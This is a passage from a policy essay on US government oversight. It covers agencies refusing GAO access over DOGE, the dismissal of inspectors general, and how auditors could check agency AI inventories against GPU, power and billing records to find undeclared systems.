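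### How common refusals are

DOGE is an unusually political subject, so these reviews probably overstate the difficulty of an ordinary AI audit. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said in NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work, though more slowly. But she had told staff in May about "some outright denials", and GAO doesn't count how many of its reviews have trouble getting records.

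Officials at that May meeting named OMB, the SBA and the departments of Education, Commerce, and Housing and Urban Development as particularly uncooperative. OMB matters most here because GAO would need OMB's fuller version of the AI inventory. The OMB director is also one of the two officials who can certify that GAO may not sue.

Agencies also resisted GAO before this administration. NOTUS reports that the Education Department under President Biden regularly delayed giving GAO information about student aid forms until members of Congress intervened. GAO then completed the review and exposed serious errors. Given the outcome of the Cheney case, pressure from Congress is probably still GAO's most useful means of enforcement, and that pressure depends on whether the majority party wants the answer.

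### The removal of inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general, by Government Executive's (2026) count. Section 403 requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House cited "changing priorities" as the reason in a two-sentence email. The agencies then cut the inspectors general off from their devices, networks and buildings.

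Eight of the inspectors general whom President Trump fired sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that losing the chance to serve out a 30-day notice period was not irreparable harm, and that the President could lawfully remove them again after giving notice. She postponed deciding on any other remedy until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

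The Supreme Court has since ruled that the President must be able to remove subordinates, but it is not yet clear how far the ruling reaches. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a later decision in which a district judge held that Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers. That decision relied on an 1886 precedent about officers appointed by department heads, so it may help inspectors general chosen by agency heads, as at the National Labor Relations Board, more than those appointed by the President. In July 2026, Reyes set a timetable for the inspectors general and the government to prepare for summary judgment, which would decide the case without a trial.

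Many of the vacated inspector general (IG) posts stayed empty. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* found that 55% of the 38 posts that the President fills had no confirmed IG at the end of 2025. The offices kept working under acting heads, but the average Cabinet department's IG office had lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors General*. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that these offices were completing fewer audits and investigations.

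Independence is a separate concern. Government Executive reported in May 2026 that most of the confirmed replacements had worked in one of Trump's administrations, although the latest nominees had generally worked in an IG's office. An August news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman (2026) as *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* describes one IG, a former Republican congressman, publicly praising Trump and attacking a Democratic governor. An IG with these loyalties might search thoroughly for a forgotten server, but is less likely to pursue a system that the White House wants to keep secret.

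Even an IG who presses for records may not get them. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* quotes a March 2026 letter in which Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's IG, told Congress that the agency's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.

### What auditors of AI examined

Auditors gained access for several reviews of agency AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes two reviews at Homeland Security. Bracken's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) covers a review of the IRS by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Bracken also covered the SBA inspector general's September review, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) covers a review at the Defense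 Department.

| Auditor and agency | What the auditor examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, Homeland Security | Whether the January 2026 inventory had the required information | It did |
| Inspector general, Homeland Security (earlier audit) | Internal inventory and public reporting | 66 uses left out of public reporting without formal justification |
| Tax inspector general, IRS | Interviews and impact assessments | Four of five uses had no testing documents |
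| Inspector general, SBA | AI policies, governance and the inventory | A fraud-detection pilot was missing from the inventory |
| GAO, Defense | Survey of ten parts of the department about one use each | Uneven safeguards |

None of these accounts mentions auditors comparing an inventory with GPU, power, network or billing data. They are press summaries, so they may have left out such a check. But all the findings are the kind that auditors make by reading documents and asking questions.

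An inventory entry can pass a check of required fields while containing very little information. A later version of Homeland Security's inventory lists Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app used by immigration officers. When asked about monitoring for harm to people's rights, the department wrote that it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results from them.

The audit that found 66 omissions is closer to what accounting requires, because it compared two lists. But the department wrote both, so the audit would have missed any system that was on neither. Comparing the internal list with purchase records would have been a better test.

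The SBA case is the most encouraging because a search for contracts with companies that sell AI would probably have found it. In January 2026, the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. That is about the cost of renting the eight-GPU server for a year. Federal contracting documents called it the "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", so a search of contract titles for "AI" would have missed it. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, but OMB's rules require agencies to list pilots either way.

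The omission may have been innocent. The SBA published its 2025 inventory in March 2026, two months late, and the agency may have thought that a pilot that began in January belonged in the next one. Either way, an auditor found a system missing from the published list without measuring power use. The SBA's managers also answered their own IG's questions while the agency was ignoring GAO's questions about DOGE, so an agency that refuses one auditor may still cooperate with another.

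Defense Department officials told GAO that staff had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and that the true number was probably higher. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions. An auditor who measured the department's total computing could not yet subtract the computing used by declared AI, because the department doesn't have a complete list of its AI.

### Authority or technical capacity

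One view is that auditors mainly lack the power to obtain records. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the lawmakers who requested the review of the CFPB's reorganisation, told NOTUS that Congress should start issuing subpoenas if agencies won't cooperate. The DOGE reviews support this view, since GAO needed only a list of permissions, which it could read without advanced technology. The ability to recognise a language model from its power draw would not have helped auditors at the SBA or Veterans Affairs, which did not respond.

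The opposing view is that auditors already have enough legal authority but lack the staff and skills to use it. The 2026 AI audits seem to support this, since the auditors gained access but apparently did not ask for the GPU logs or cloud bills they were legally entitled to.

The chance that an audit finds an undeclared model is roughly:

P = a × c × d

Here, a is the chance of obtaining the records, c is the chance that the auditor compares them with the inventory, and d is the chance that the comparison reveals the model. In the personnel review, 15 of the 25 agencies gave GAO a usable answer, so 0.6 is a reasonable pessimistic figure for a. Suppose d is 0.8, as in the earlier example with two independent records. If the auditor always makes the comparison (c = 1), the chance of finding the model is 48%. Raising d to 0.95 through better technology would increase that chance to 57%, while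 raising a to 0.9 through better access would increase it to 72%.

In this example, authority matters more than technology, and the difference is probably larger than the figures show, because an agency with something to hide is more likely than others to refuse. But neither improvement helps if c is zero, and c appears to have been close to zero in the AI audits. I think the low value of c is the main limit at agencies that cooperate. Their auditors have the authority, and much of the work needs only ordinary IT auditing skills, such as matching a cloud bill to a list or checking DNS lookups against known AI services. GAO checked sign-in logs at the National Labor Relations Board and assessed 14 security controls at the Treasury, so it already has staff who can do this kind of work.

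A shortage of staff constrains auditors more than a lack of skill. An inspector general's office that has lost a fifth of its people may reasonably decide that investigating fraud is more urgent than checking an AI inventory. Only a few audits would need specialists in power measurement, so one team could serve many offices.

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency is the natural place for such a team because it coordinates the offices. However, Government Executive reports that a House bill would abolish the council, after GAO found that it often failed to meet requirements when investigating complaints against inspectors general. The House Oversight Committee (2026) has asked the council for a plan to fix those problems.

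More audit staff would help very little if an agency refuses to hand over its records. An inspector general could subpoena the vendor, but would need to know which vendor it was. GAO would need support from Congress or a judge willing to depart from the Cheney ruling.

### The security objection

Agencies could object that giving auditors central access to these records would be dangerous. If every agency's GPU registers, network records and power readings were kept in a single store, a foreign intelligence service could learn where the government runs its AI and when those systems are busy by breaking into one place instead of dozens of agencies. Detailed power readings might also reveal something about a model's design.

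The sensitivity of these records is a good reason not to collect all of them, but a weak reason to refuse an audit. Section 716 requires GAO to keep an agency's records as confidential as the head of the agency is required to keep them. The government already accepts some central collection, since CISA combines data from many agencies' networks. And the executive order that created DOGE directed agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and systems. An agency that followed that order can't easily argue that a list of permissions is too sensitive to show GAO.

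Auditors can do most of their checking without detailed logs. For a routine check, they need only monthly GPU-hours for each machine, cloud charges for each account and a list of the AI services that each office contacted. The agency or the vendor can keep the detailed logs until a discrepancy justifies asking for them.

To let the auditor detect later changes to those logs, the agency could send a daily digest, a short number calculated from the log's contents. If somebody altered the log afterwards, its digest would no longer match the auditor's copy. Anyone who stole the digests would learn almost nothing about the logs. The method would not expose a log that was false from the start. A digest also can't restore a deleted log, so an auditor who suspected deliberate concealment would still want full copies.

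A central store should exclude records of classified systems, which cleared auditors can inspect where the agency keeps them. Leaving them out would weaken the inventory check very little, because the law already exempts most classified systems from the inventory.
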